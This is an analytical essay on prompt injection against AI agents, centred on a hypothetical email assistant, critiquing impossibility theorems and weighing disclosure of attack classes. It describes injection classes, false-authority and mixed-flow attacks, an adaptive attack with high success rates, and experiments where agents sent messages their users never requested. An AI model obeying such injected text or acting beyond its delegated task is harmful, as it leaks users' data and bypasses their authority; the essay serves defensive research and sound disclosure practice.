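# Publishing attack classes derived from the architecture of AI agents: soundness, dual-use risk and disclosure

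## What an architecture-based attack analysis is, and why publishing one is disputed

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory or other systems so that its output causes actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file, running code or sending a message for a user. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source enters the model's input and leads the agent to depart from what its operator or user wants. Security researchers usually find such attacks by trying them. An architecture-based analysis instead starts from the design of the model or agent and infers which kinds of attack that design must leave open, whether or not anyone has carried one out.

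Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argued that no training or filtering inside a standard model can guarantee complete protection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion for a different reason: an agent often has no way to check the claims strangers make to it. Work like this is dual-use because defenders can use it to redesign agents and attackers can use it to find weaknesses. Often no complete fix exists when the paper comes out.

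### How an instruction and an email become the same kind of object

The example throughout is a hypothetical email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches its user's calendar and can send messages. The company that operates it has given it a standing instruction to send a message only when the user has asked for one. A stranger then emails to ask for the user's Thursday schedule. A human secretary would know at once that the instruction came from their employer and the request came from a stranger.

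The assistant runs on a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. The model uses one table of embeddings for all text, so the token "send" gets the same numbers whether the operator or the stranger wrote it. Pant and colleagues point out that the numbers carry no tag recording who wrote the token.

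All these embeddings form a single sequence, the context. For the email assistant, it contains the operator's instruction, the user's request, the calendar search results, and the stranger's email. The model processes this sequence through attention. At each position, it computes a weighted sum of information from the positions up to that point, with weights that depend on the content found there, and it repeats this through many layers. It then uses the result at the last position to compute a probability for each possible next token. To send a message, the model outputs a few tokens that name the sending tool and fill in a recipient. The operator's instruction and the stranger's email have both fed into the same sums that produce those tokens. The model must give the email some weight to be able to summarize it.

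Developers usually use markers to divide the context into roles such as system, user and tool output, each with a different level of authority (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). The model is supposed to treat text marked as tool output as information, never as instructions. But the markers are themselves tokens in the stream that label the text, and how far the model respects those labels depends on training.

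The model can still treat the two texts differently. Position, style and markers are all evidence of provenance (where a text came from, and so how far it deserves trust), and a trained model often gets provenance right. But nothing in the design enforces the difference when the model gets it wrong. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that inside the model there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'".

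*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares prompt injection with two older cases of confusion between data and instructions. In a buffer overflow, an attacker's data spills into memory that controls the program; bounds checks and memory that cannot execute data addressed this. In SQL injection, a web form's input becomes part of a database command; parameterized queries fixed this by passing the input separately. The paper lists prompt injection as still "open". SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell the command from the data, but ordinary language has no grammar that allows this, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt-injection attacks, reports that researchers broadly agree that, in practice, the problem can be contained but not solved. That judgment concerns models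 as developers now build them, and Pant and colleagues exempt from their own result any design that enforces separation between data and instructions.

### The agent around the model, and the ways to attack it

The model reaches the mailbox only through the harness, the ordinary software that runs its tool calls, holds permissions and handles its output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools in a loop. In the email assistant, the model requests a calendar search, the harness runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Some outputs carry authority, namely refusing a request, calling a tool or writing to memory. A harness can subject these control decisions to a fixed rule, for instance that no message leaves until the user clicks a button. A model on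 its own gives only a probabilistic guarantee. According to the paper, if it blocks unauthorized access 99% of the time, attackers can still exploit the remaining 1%.

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the agent's prompt, and indirect when the text arrives in material the agent retrieves, such as a web page or an email. The stranger writing to the email assistant could only use indirect injection, and the user would be a victim who did nothing unusual. In a jailbreak, by contrast, a user gets the model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. The two overlap because a jailbreak can be the goal of an injection, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*. They add that the same text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to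 a database. The specific text or file that carries out an attack is its payload.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian disagree with the many definitions that describe prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email could cause harm without containing a hidden command, because the statement may be false. But if the statement is true, an assistant that ignored everything in the email would fail to do its job. This is a good reason to define prompt injection by its effect on the agent, as above, and not by whether the text looks like an order. The definition also affects the choice of remedy, because an author who blames the flaw on a lack of separation between instructions and data will recommend stronger separation, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think would block legitimate work along with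 the attacks.

### A weakness, an attack class and a working attack

A researcher who has analyzed the email assistant could publish a weakness in its design, an attack class that follows from the weakness, or a working attack on a named product. People who argue about "publishing the attack" can easily have different ones in mind.

A weakness is a general flaw in a design. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the standard catalogues of software flaws, defines a weakness in its *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability as an exploitable instance of one or more weaknesses in a product. The American standards body NIST instead calls a vulnerability a kind of weakness, in definitions that CERT/CC, a center for coordinating disclosure, reproduces in its guide. MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses has an entry for prompt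 injection, *CWE-1427*, which describes products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to tell user input from the developer's directives. In the email assistant, the weakness is that strangers' mail enters the same context from which the model decides whether to send.

An attack class is a family of attacks that share a mechanism. One class that follows almost directly from that weakness is mail that leads the assistant to send something its user never asked for. Pant and colleagues list several classes, including outside text that changes what a model refuses, text that triggers a tool call outside the permitted policy, and text that is written into memory and so continues to influence later turns. The email assistant has no long-term memory, so memory attacks don't currently apply to it, but the analysis already predicts them if its operator adds one.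 Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian instead sort attacks by whether the attacker misrepresents a request's origin or authority, manipulates the standards by which the agent judges it legitimate, or exploits several requests mixed together in one message.

A working attack is a payload that succeeds against a particular product, and each class can have an enormous number of them. *SoK* puts the number of possible 50-token sequences at around 10^250, for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, though effective injections are far from arbitrary sequences. In practice, too, payloads accumulate much faster than classes. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden, who ran two automated attack tools against the same small model and then retrained the model on what each tool found. One tool produced 7,132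 working attacks and the other 4,282, yet the model trained on the larger collection did worse against unfamiliar attacks. At its worst, attackers hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 of 40 for the other. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had picked tasks they knew to be weak spots, but the pattern held in three of their four set-ups. They attribute it at least partly to the tools rewording a few techniques. If they are right, a short description of a new class may be worth more to a defender, and presumably to an attacker, than thousands of payloads.

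A bug report about the email assistant names the product and version, gives the email that caused the trouble, lists the steps to reproduce it and records that the assistant sent the calendar to an outsider. After making a change, the vendor can repeat the steps to see whether the problem is gone. An architecture-based analysis may include no email at all. Its premises are that strangers' text enters the context, that the computation processing this text also produces the decision to send, and that the harness checks nothing before sending. It concludes that some email could cause an unauthorized message, in this assistant and in any other with the same design, including products the author has never used. It does not specify what that email looks like or how often it would work. One failed attempt does not refute the analysis, but a false premise would. For example, if the harness holds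 every message until the user approves the exact text and recipient, the conclusion about unauthorized sending does not follow.

### Where the usual rule for software bugs breaks down

For ordinary bugs, researchers have settled on coordinated disclosure. The finder privately tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after an agreed delay, called the embargo. This approach depends on having someone to tell, something they can change, and a date after which publication will do little damage because users have the fix.

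Working attacks on named products often meet these conditions. A record in GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the software-development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. It gives the affected version ranges and the release at which each one ends, so a customer knows what to install. GCVE counts 19 product vulnerabilities under this weakness, among them one from August 2026 in versions of an Amazon agent toolkit before 0.8.0. (The true number is probably higher, since MITRE warns that indirect injection and jailbreaks may belong under other root causes.)

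Even a working attack on a named product may leave the vendor with no bug to patch. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* described how a planted text file could take over two widely used coding agents, in more than 90% of attempts on one and about half on the other. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reported that the companies had no bug to patch, because the agents are meant to follow such files.

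This difficulty applies to attack classes in general. MITRE notes that one weakness can be the root cause of many vulnerabilities in many products, so an author who predicts a class may have to notify dozens of vendors without a complete list of them. Each vendor can block the payloads it has seen, but rewordings continue to work, so an embargo that lasts until the class disappears might never end. The rule is even harder to apply to the weakness alone. MITRE has already catalogued it and a national security agency has blogged about it, so keeping quiet now would protect hardly anyone.

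So the dispute is mostly about the middle of the range, the step from a weakness everyone knows to a class of attack that attackers may not have thought of. The argument for publishing that step is that it can lead developers to change their designs, which a patch for one payload will not do. David C reports that many security professionals assume prompt injection resembles SQL injection, and so presumably expect a similar fix. He instead recommends giving a model that processes a party's text no more privileges than that party has, a principle from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this principle, the email assistant would lose its sending tool whenever a stranger's mail is in its context. Operators have little reason to accept that inconvenience if they have never heard of the attack class.

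The argument against publishing these attacks is that attackers can act on them sooner than designers can. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools aimed at AI agents. This shows demand for such attacks, but not that criminals get their ideas from research papers. A defender of publication could cite Constantin (2026), who described in *AI agent security* how four research teams broke agents in four ways within ten days in July, and who traced all four attacks to one flaw. If skilled people keep finding the same flaw independently, withholding one more paper would not delay attackers much. But professional researchers are not the attackers one would most worry about informing. A narrower dispute is whether to print the prompts themselves, which an author can avoid by describing only how the attacks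 work.

Anyone who has such an analysis, or has to review one, therefore faces three questions. Is the prediction sound, given how the model and the agent around it work? If so, would publishing it do more good than harm? And if it would, whom should the author tell first, how long should they wait before publishing, and how much detail should they include?

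## Checking an argument from how transformers process context

In June 2026, Pant and colleagues presented their argument as a theorem, with definitions, numbered assumptions and a proof, so a reviewer can check each step. The proof supports a modest conclusion about what nobody can guarantee, but in places the researchers draw a much stronger one.

### What the theorem claims

The theorem concerns a model that receives a trusted prefix from the developer, followed by untrusted content from someone else. In the email assistant, the prefix is the standing instruction to send only when the user asks, and the stranger's email is the untrusted content. The model uses the combined text to compute a probability for every action it can take. The paper singles out the control decisions among these actions, including routing a request to one policy or another.

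They then define a security property called Semantic-Faithful Control. It requires that whenever two untrusted texts mean the same thing, the model gives each control decision exactly the same probability for both. If C(s, u) stands for the probabilities of the control decisions given prefix s and untrusted text u, the condition is:

If u and u′ mean the same thing, then C(s, u) = C(s, u′) for every prefix s.

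What counts as "the same thing" depends on the application. The paper's cautious reading covers only differences of encoding, such as look-alike characters, base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits) or an added string of meaningless tokens. Under this property, an assistant may refuse a request because it is harmful, but may not refuse a request written in plain English and comply with the same request in base64.

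The authors list four attack classes that the property captures. Besides outside text that changes a refusal, triggers a forbidden tool call or gets into memory, they include a string of meaningless tokens that turns the refusal of a harmful request into compliance. (This last is usually a jailbreak, since the attacker is typically the user.)

The shared pipeline is the single computation that processes trusted and untrusted text together and produces the control decisions. The theorem is that no mechanism working solely inside this pipeline can guarantee the property for all inputs. Safety training and role markers both work inside it.

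### The proof, step by step

The proof starts from the shared embedding table. Instructions and data share many words, so a single embedding can't show who wrote the token. This is true of standard models, but it doesn't prove much by itself, because a model's output never depends on one token alone.

Next comes attention. Take the position at which the assistant is about to produce either the start of a tool call or something else. The authors call such positions control-relevant. The update that attention computes there splits into two sums:

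update = Σ αⱼvⱼ over trusted positions + Σ αⱼvⱼ over untrusted positions

Here vⱼ is the information from position j and αⱼ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, so if the trusted text gets 0.7, the stranger's email gets the other 0.3. In the paper, the control path counts as exposed whenever the untrusted weights add up to more than zero. Standard attention always meets this condition unless a mask blocks the untrusted positions, because it computes the weights with exponentials, which are never zero. So an unmasked email always enters the computation behind the decision to send. This step of the proof doesn't show how much the email affects that decision, because later layers could amplify or cancel its contribution.

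The third step is to work out how well anyone could recover provenance from the model's internal representations. It uses total variation distance (TV), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, the distributions are those of the model's representations of trusted and untrusted passages. Any region of the representation space contains some share of the trusted representations and some share of the untrusted ones. TV is the largest difference between those two shares across all regions. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

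The best possible guesser looks at a representation and names whichever source produces it more often. It can only go wrong where the two distributions overlap. The overlap has size 1 − TV, and when both sources are equally common the guesser's error is half of that:

P = ½(1 − TV)

If the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources is 0.9, the best possible guesser misidentifies a passage's source ½ × (1 − 0.9), or 5%, of the time. Out of 1,000 passages drawn equally from both sources, it gets about 50 wrong. At TV = 0 it gets about 500 wrong, the same as guessing at random.

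The formula is a textbook result, but the 5% is not an attack success rate, because a model can mistake an email's provenance and still do nothing harmful. On the other hand, an attacker doesn't draw passages at random and will look for text in the overlap, where mistakes are much more common than 5%. The authors extend the bound to attackers who choose their text by putting the smallest TV such an attacker can reach into the same formula. They expect that distance to shrink as the attacker's budget grows, but say they haven't proved it.

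The step also needs TV to be below 1, since otherwise the error is zero. For single embeddings this follows from the shared vocabulary. For the deeper representations, which feed control decisions, the paper assumes it. The reason given is that processing both kinds of text in one space would in practice keep their representations from separating perfectly. That doesn't follow, because a single network can send two kinds of input to separate regions, as any accurate classifier does. In the email assistant, the operator's instruction always comes first, so position alone might identify it. The assumption may well be true of current models, and the paper offers measurements in support, but a reviewer should treat it as an empirical premise.

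The last part of the argument is a lemma about finite training. The stranger can phrase and encode the same request in a huge number of ways, and developers can train on only some of them. Suppose training has taught the assistant to refuse 10,000 versions of the request. Nothing in the design requires it to treat version 10,001 the same way, so its past refusals don't guarantee that it will refuse the next version.

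The theorem is that no defense inside the pipeline can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control. Untrusted text reaches the control decisions, and no filter inside the pipeline can sort text by provenance without error, so any defense there has to rely on learned behavior, which finite training can't certify on every encoding.

### The designs it leaves out

The authors exempt three kinds of design. The first uses separate encoder networks for trusted and untrusted text, which exchange information only through a restricted interface. The second uses typed attention, where a hard mask keeps untrusted positions from feeding the trusted computation behind control decisions. In the third, a policy engine outside the model decides on tool calls, routing and memory writes.

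A design that is exempt from the proof isn't necessarily safe, or even useful. Typed attention illustrates both problems.

*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes a mask, applied in every layer, that stops positions outside a marked span of text from attending to anything inside it. In a pure transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so the mask guarantees that whatever the model computes outside the span depends only on the other tokens and on the span's length and position. But the mask also prevents an assistant from summarizing an email inside the span. Pant and colleagues likewise note that a model would be useless if its control-relevant positions gave no attention to user content. An ordinary model produces its summaries and its tool calls from the same run of positions, so a designer who wants typed attention has to separate the two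 first.

A paper's mechanism may also fail to provide the guarantee it states. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) ranks tokens by source, from the system prompt down to web pages, and offers a proof that lower-trust tokens cannot influence higher-trust ones. The attention mask as printed stops tokens from reading other tokens with more trust than their own. A web page's tokens therefore can't read the system prompt, but more trusted tokens can still read the web page, which is the influence the proof is meant to rule out. Gupta reports no successful attacks among 346 test prompts. The printed formula doesn't explain that result, so either the code differs from the paper or something else stopped the attacks. Reversing the inequality in the mask would repair the proof, but then a token with enough trust to call the sending tool could not read the email.

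Softer designs avoid this drawback but lose the guarantee. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) adds a label for each token's origin and a trained bias that discourages the assistant's positions from attending to untrusted text. The paper calls this an architectural guarantee, but a finite bias reduces an attention weight without making it zero, so the untrusted sum remains and the control path is still exposed in Pant and colleagues' sense. ASIDE, an earlier design, gives instructions and data different embeddings, but the model still has to learn from finite examples what to do with the difference. Pant and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that ASIDE provides exactly the separation their result requires.

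External policy engines are the strongest candidates for the exemption. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, verified a guarantee for one such design using a proof assistant, software that checks every logical step. In this design, an external monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. Under stated conditions, including a plan fixed in advance and injections limited to a single tool call, an injection then leaks nothing that the agent's own task would not already reveal. The result is narrow, and the design limits what an agent can do, since an assistant that loses its sending tool when it reads an email can't reply to it.

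### The comparison with code and data in memory

Pant and colleagues support their case with a comparison to computer memory. Most computers follow John von Neumann's design of keeping programs and data in the same memory, and a buffer overflow lets an attacker's data run as code. Pant and colleagues liken the embedding space to this shared memory and the attention mechanism to the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. They also liken a system prompt token to a machine instruction, and a prompt injection to an overflow exploit.

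They date the first warnings to a 1972 report for the US Air Force and count about three decades before the defenses matured. Programmers added bounds checks and safer library functions, which address the root cause. In 1998 StackGuard introduced canaries, values placed in memory so that a program can detect when an overflow has overwritten them. Address space layout randomization made it harder for attackers to know where code and data were in memory. In 2003 AMD introduced a hardware bit that marks regions of memory as not executable, and operating systems widely supported it from 2004. Attackers found ways around each of the last three measures. They used leaked memory contents to defeat canaries and randomization, and when they could no longer run their own code, they chained together pieces of code already in the program. Control-flow integrity, which restricts where a program can jump,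 and memory-safe languages such as Rust came later.

The paper compares defenses against prompt injection to defenses against memory corruption. Guardrail classifiers correspond to stack canaries, and architectural separation, which is still a proposal, corresponds to the non-executable bit. Nobody has yet built a counterpart to memory-safe languages. The paper infers that prompt injection will also need layers of defense, and that no single guardrail should be trusted completely.

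The advice is sensible, but the comparison is looser than the paper's term "isomorphism", which would mean an exact match of structure. (The paper does say that the comparison plays no part in its formal proof.) A program counter points to one instruction at a time, and a region of memory is either executable or not. Attention blends everything in the context to varying degrees, so there is no permission bit to check. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) makes a similar comparison and observes that processors check page permissions rather than guess from the bytes whether something is code. This works because ordinary data seldom needs to run as code, whereas an email often has a legitimate reason to influence what an assistant does. If the user has said to accept any meeting proposed for this week, a stranger's email proposing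 one has to be able to cause a reply.

The later episode, in which attackers turned a program's own code against it, is probably the more useful part of the history, because it showed that data could still affect what the code did after the two were separated. An agent with perfect separation could be vulnerable to a similar attack if its trusted part makes choices based on values taken from an untrusted email.

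Dongol compares prompt injection with a different hardware flaw. Modern processors speculate, meaning they guess what a program will do next and start on it early. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks extracted secrets from the traces of that work. Researchers responded by asking whether a program leaks anything under speculation that it wouldn't leak when run in order. Dongol asks the same about agents, comparing each one with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but whose model never obeys untrusted text. Suppose a calendar assistant is meant to send the user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that extracts a password reset code counts as a leak, but one that extracts the availability does not, because the attacker could have got that by requesting a meeting. This comparison gives reviewers a security property to test agents against, which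 the comparison with buffer overflows does not.

### Where the proof falls short

Semantic-Faithful Control, the property Pant and colleagues chose, is extremely strict. Suppose the assistant refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9990 in plain text and 0.9991 in base64. Over 10,000 attempts, we would expect ten failures in plain text and nine in base64, a difference no operator would notice. Yet this violates the property just as a fall from 0.9990 to 0.0010 would, because the two probabilities aren't equal. Real models compute probabilities to many decimal places, and almost any change to the input will shift some of them. So very likely no current model satisfies the property, but that is almost no evidence about how secure the models are.

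Pant and colleagues base their strict requirement on noninterference, a classical security property under which one party's inputs have no effect on what another party observes. The standard version for random systems also requires equal output distributions, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains. But *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) notes that most real systems can't achieve noninterference because they always leak something, and describes decades of work on measuring how much. Dongol rejects noninterference for agents because a useful agent lets outside content influence it and discloses some data by design.

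An obvious repair is to allow a tolerance, such as a difference of at most 0.01 in the probability of each control decision between equivalent texts. The 0.9990 and 0.9991 case would then pass. The finite-training lemma would still hold, since 10,000 correct refusals don't guarantee that the next version stays within the tolerance either. A claim that every model must break the tolerance would need a new proof, because the existing one doesn't show that the shifts are large.

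An assistant can satisfy Semantic-Faithful Control and still be open to the most obvious attack. Suppose it sends the user's schedule to every stranger who asks, in any wording and any encoding. It treats equivalent requests exactly alike, so it satisfies the property perfectly on the paper's cautious reading. A broader reading of "the same thing" would avoid this by treating an email that contains a request for the schedule as equivalent to the same email without it whenever the task is only to summarize. But then someone has to decide which parts of an email are relevant to a task, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that mathematics can't settle which social norm makes an action appropriate. The corollary that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible doesn't address this gap between the property and prompt injection.

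The most serious logical problem is in the last step of the main proof. The lemma shows that training on some versions of a request doesn't guarantee correct behavior on a new one. The final step goes from this to the claim that the equality fails for the new version. That doesn't follow, because the model may still handle the new version correctly. By the same reasoning, a network trained on a million sums must add some pair of numbers incorrectly, when all we know is that the million examples don't rule it out.

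A simple case shows that the step is invalid. Suppose a model gives each control decision one fixed probability when a certain number in its control-relevant state is above a cutoff, and another when the number is below it. The operator's instruction decides which side the number falls on, and the email shifts the number a little but never across the cutoff. This model satisfies all the premises, since it has a shared embedding, the email enters a state on which the control decisions depend, the representations of trusted and untrusted text can overlap, and training has covered finitely many examples. Yet it treats every pair of equivalent texts identically. Nobody would want this model, since it never refuses a request on the basis of its content, but it shows that the theorem needs a further premise that the control decisions respond to untrusted text. The authors state assumptions of this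 kind elsewhere in the paper, but say that the main result doesn't require them.

They use those assumptions in a separate proposition: if a change of encoding disturbs a control-relevant state, the output changes for almost all such disturbances. "Almost all" here means that the exceptions take up zero volume in a continuous space. But attackers can only submit text, and the set of all possible texts is a list of separate points that also has zero volume, so every text an attacker could send might be among the exceptions. I doubt that real models are like this, and the proposition is a reasonable guide to what to expect, but it doesn't rule this possibility out.

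The argument depends less on the provenance formula than the formula's place in the paper suggests. Semantic-Faithful Control compares two untrusted texts with each other, and a model that knew with certainty that both came from a stranger could still refuse one and obey the other. The discussion of position markers includes a similar concession, that perfect knowledge of provenance would not be enough. So a reviewer who showed that the representations don't overlap would have refuted an assumption but left most of the argument intact.

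The proof also didn't lead anyone to the four attack classes. The paper cites work from 2023 for both indirect injection and the meaningless suffixes that turn refusals into compliance. A theorem that explains known attacks may be useful, but it hasn't passed the test of correctly predicting a new one. Because the attacks were already known, publishing the list gives attackers little new information, which affects how much caution this paper called for.

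The argument still shows that nothing in a standard model's design makes it treat equivalent untrusted texts alike, and that no finite amount of training or testing can prove that it will. That is a good reason not to rely on the model's judgment alone to keep a stranger's email from triggering the sending tool. But the theorem gives no failure rate, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that fails once in ten attempts from one that fails once in a billion. The paper's discussion is mostly careful on this point, calling the result an impossibility of perfect prevention and recommending several layers of defense. Elsewhere the paper claims that no defense within the shared pipeline can have a failure rate of zero, and that attackers will keep getting past such defenses. The first claim depends on the faulty step. The second is a forecast, and it may be a good one, but it rests on the record of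 past attacks rather than the theorem.

### Other versions of the argument

Pant and colleagues describe their theorem as, to their knowledge, the first impossibility theorem specific to prompt injection, but at least two others came earlier in 2026. In February, Bhattarai and Vu published a theorem about systems that put trusted and untrusted text into one stream and decide what counts as a command from the text alone. They concluded that an attacker can forge a command against any learned classifier in such a system with nonzero probability. Their proof is only a sketch and largely asserts that rules based on content are forgeable by construction. The theorem has the same sort of gap as Pant and colleagues', since nobody can fool a classifier that treats nothing as a command. But Bhattarai and Vu state their theorem's limits unusually clearly. They claim only that training alone can't provide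 a deterministic guarantee when nothing outside the model verifies where text came from, not that attackers will compromise every deployment or that defenses never help. Pant and colleagues' result would be easier to defend if it were limited in the same way.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (April 2026) studied wrappers, software that rewrites each prompt before it reaches the model. They proved that no wrapper can do all of the following: give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe. In the proof, each prompt has a danger score and is safe if that score is below a threshold. They consider a prompt exactly at the threshold, with safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. A wrapper that leaves those safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites must also leave this prompt unchanged, even though it isn't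 safe.

A proof assistant has checked Bhatt and colleagues' argument, and they set out its scope in detail. They exclude safety training, changes to the model, output filters and human review, and they give a counterexample for each condition a reader might want to drop. They also report that one model, GPT-5-Mini, produced nothing above their chosen threshold, so the theorem didn't apply to it. A proof assistant would have rejected the last step of Pant and colleagues' proof, but it can't check whether the premises describe a real system. Prompts are made of separate tokens, so they don't vary continuously. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove only that a wrapper that catches everything must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces every attack with a blank message already does this, and nobody would count that as a failure.

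Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument, from May, doesn't depend on embeddings, so it would apply even to designs that Pant and colleagues exempt. An assistant that separated instructions from data perfectly still couldn't check a false statement that a manager had approved a refund. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add that whether such undetectable cases exist in a particular deployment depends on what the agent can verify.

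The informal version of the architectural claim dates from August 2025. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) argued that the weakness follows from the attention formula, which computes its weights from learned representations and has no term for whether a source deserves trust. They compared it with cross-site scripting, where an attacker's text appears inside a trusted web page and the visitor's browser runs it as code. They called the comparison "predictive", meaning that prompt injection would also take many years to bring under control. Their argument covers the first half of Pant and colleagues' argument, the shared representation and the exposed path, but not the definitions or the part about training.

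Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning are right that the attention formula has no term for trust, but they go further and write that untrusted tokens can influence the model just as strongly as trusted ones. The formula allows this but doesn't imply it, because the weights depend on learned representations, and training can teach a model to give little weight to text marked as tool output. They also write that attention relates all pairs of tokens indiscriminately. In the models that agents normally use, however, each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, so the operator's instruction at the start is never affected by an email that follows. The email has its effect later, at the positions where the model decides what to do. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call the flaw inherent to transformers and also report that their guardrails stopped every attack they tested. These claims are compatible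 because guardrails can detect a particular set of attacks without removing the underlying weakness. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning also describe their own defenses as fragile.

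## Checking what the rest of the agent adds

Pant and colleagues' proof concerns the model, but a stranger's email can do harm only through whatever the model is connected to. If the email assistant had no sending tool, the same transformer reading the same email could at worst give its user a misleading summary. Because some attack classes don't come from the transformer at all, an author who derives them from an agent's architecture has to say which part each class comes from.

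### False context without a hidden instruction

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the norms of the setting. For example, a laboratory may send a patient's test results to her doctor but not to her employer. Each norm has five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the subject (whose information it is), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may pass, such as consent or a legal duty).

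Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from disclosures to actions by treating an agent's action as a flow from whoever requested it to whoever it affects. When a stranger asks the email assistant for Thursday's schedule, the stranger is both sender and receiver, the user is the subject, and the type is calendar data. The transmission principle is that the user must have asked for the message.

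An attacker can mislead the agent without putting a command in an email. The attacker can misrepresent the flow by giving a false value for one of these parameters, such as by stating that the user has already agreed. The attacker can also manipulate the norms, perhaps by arguing that an important client will leave unless the assistant replies at once. Or the attacker can exploit mixed flows, where an authorized request and an unauthorized one arrive in the same thread and the agent treats the user's permission as covering both.

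Familiar attacks fit the scheme too. Text that imitates a system marker gives a false sender, and text that tells the model to disregard earlier instructions claims an authority it doesn't have. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict that as models learn to resist such wording, attackers will turn to claims the agent can't check. They also expect attackers to shape an agent's early interactions or its memory so that a later request looks normal, and to hide attacks in plausible conversations between agents. An earlier benchmark they cite, ConVerse, already found privacy violations in up to 88% of attacks of this last kind.

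### What the experiments measured

The researchers used a language model to generate 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ by one clause, which either claims that the assistant already has permission to send or only invites a reply. Two of Meta's injection detectors, given only the emails, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is unsurprising, because nothing in an email shows whether such a claim is true.

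They then gave the emails to assistants whose user had asked only for a summary. Llama 3.3 70B sent a message anyway in 54.0% of cases with the false claim and 49.8% without it. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, did so in 88.2% and 85.1% of cases, respectively. The false claim added only three or four percentage points. Most of the failures came from the models' tendency to reply without being asked, which is a real problem but a different one from being deceived by false context.

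The better evidence of deception comes from an adaptive attack. One model wrote emails to an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revised them after each failure, with up to 45 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It got an unauthorized message sent in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. The emails that worked usually presented the permission as the user's own words. The attacking model had instructions to prefer this approach and could read the assistant's system prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that real attackers would find it unaided. But its first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, with success rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

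Persuasion without false claims seems weaker. It rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reached 79.0% on GPT-5.2, but the attacking model kept inserting claims that the user had consented, so the researchers treat that figure as illustrative.

Agents also made mistakes when nobody was attacking them. In 300 scenarios, a user delegated one kind of task and the agent then received a request outside it. Three models carried out 30% to 36% of these requests. After the agent had seen some legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for the other two. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined an authorized internal task with an unauthorized message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of them, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero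 for the other two.

These differences matter to anyone trying to derive the mixed-flow class from the transformer. In this test, one added sentence removed the failure in two of the three models. The model's basic design doesn't determine how often the failure happens, whatever its cause.

### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof is short. Suppose an email states that the user has agreed to share Thursday's schedule. In one possible situation the user did agree, and in another the stranger made it up. If everything the assistant can observe is the same in both, it must send the schedule with the same probability, p, in both. Its chance of carrying out the attack is then p, and its chance of blocking the legitimate request is 1 − p, so

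chance of carrying out the attack + chance of blocking the legitimate request = p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of the two chances must be 50% or more, and lowering one raises the other by the same amount. In this sense, tighter norms must block legitimate flows.

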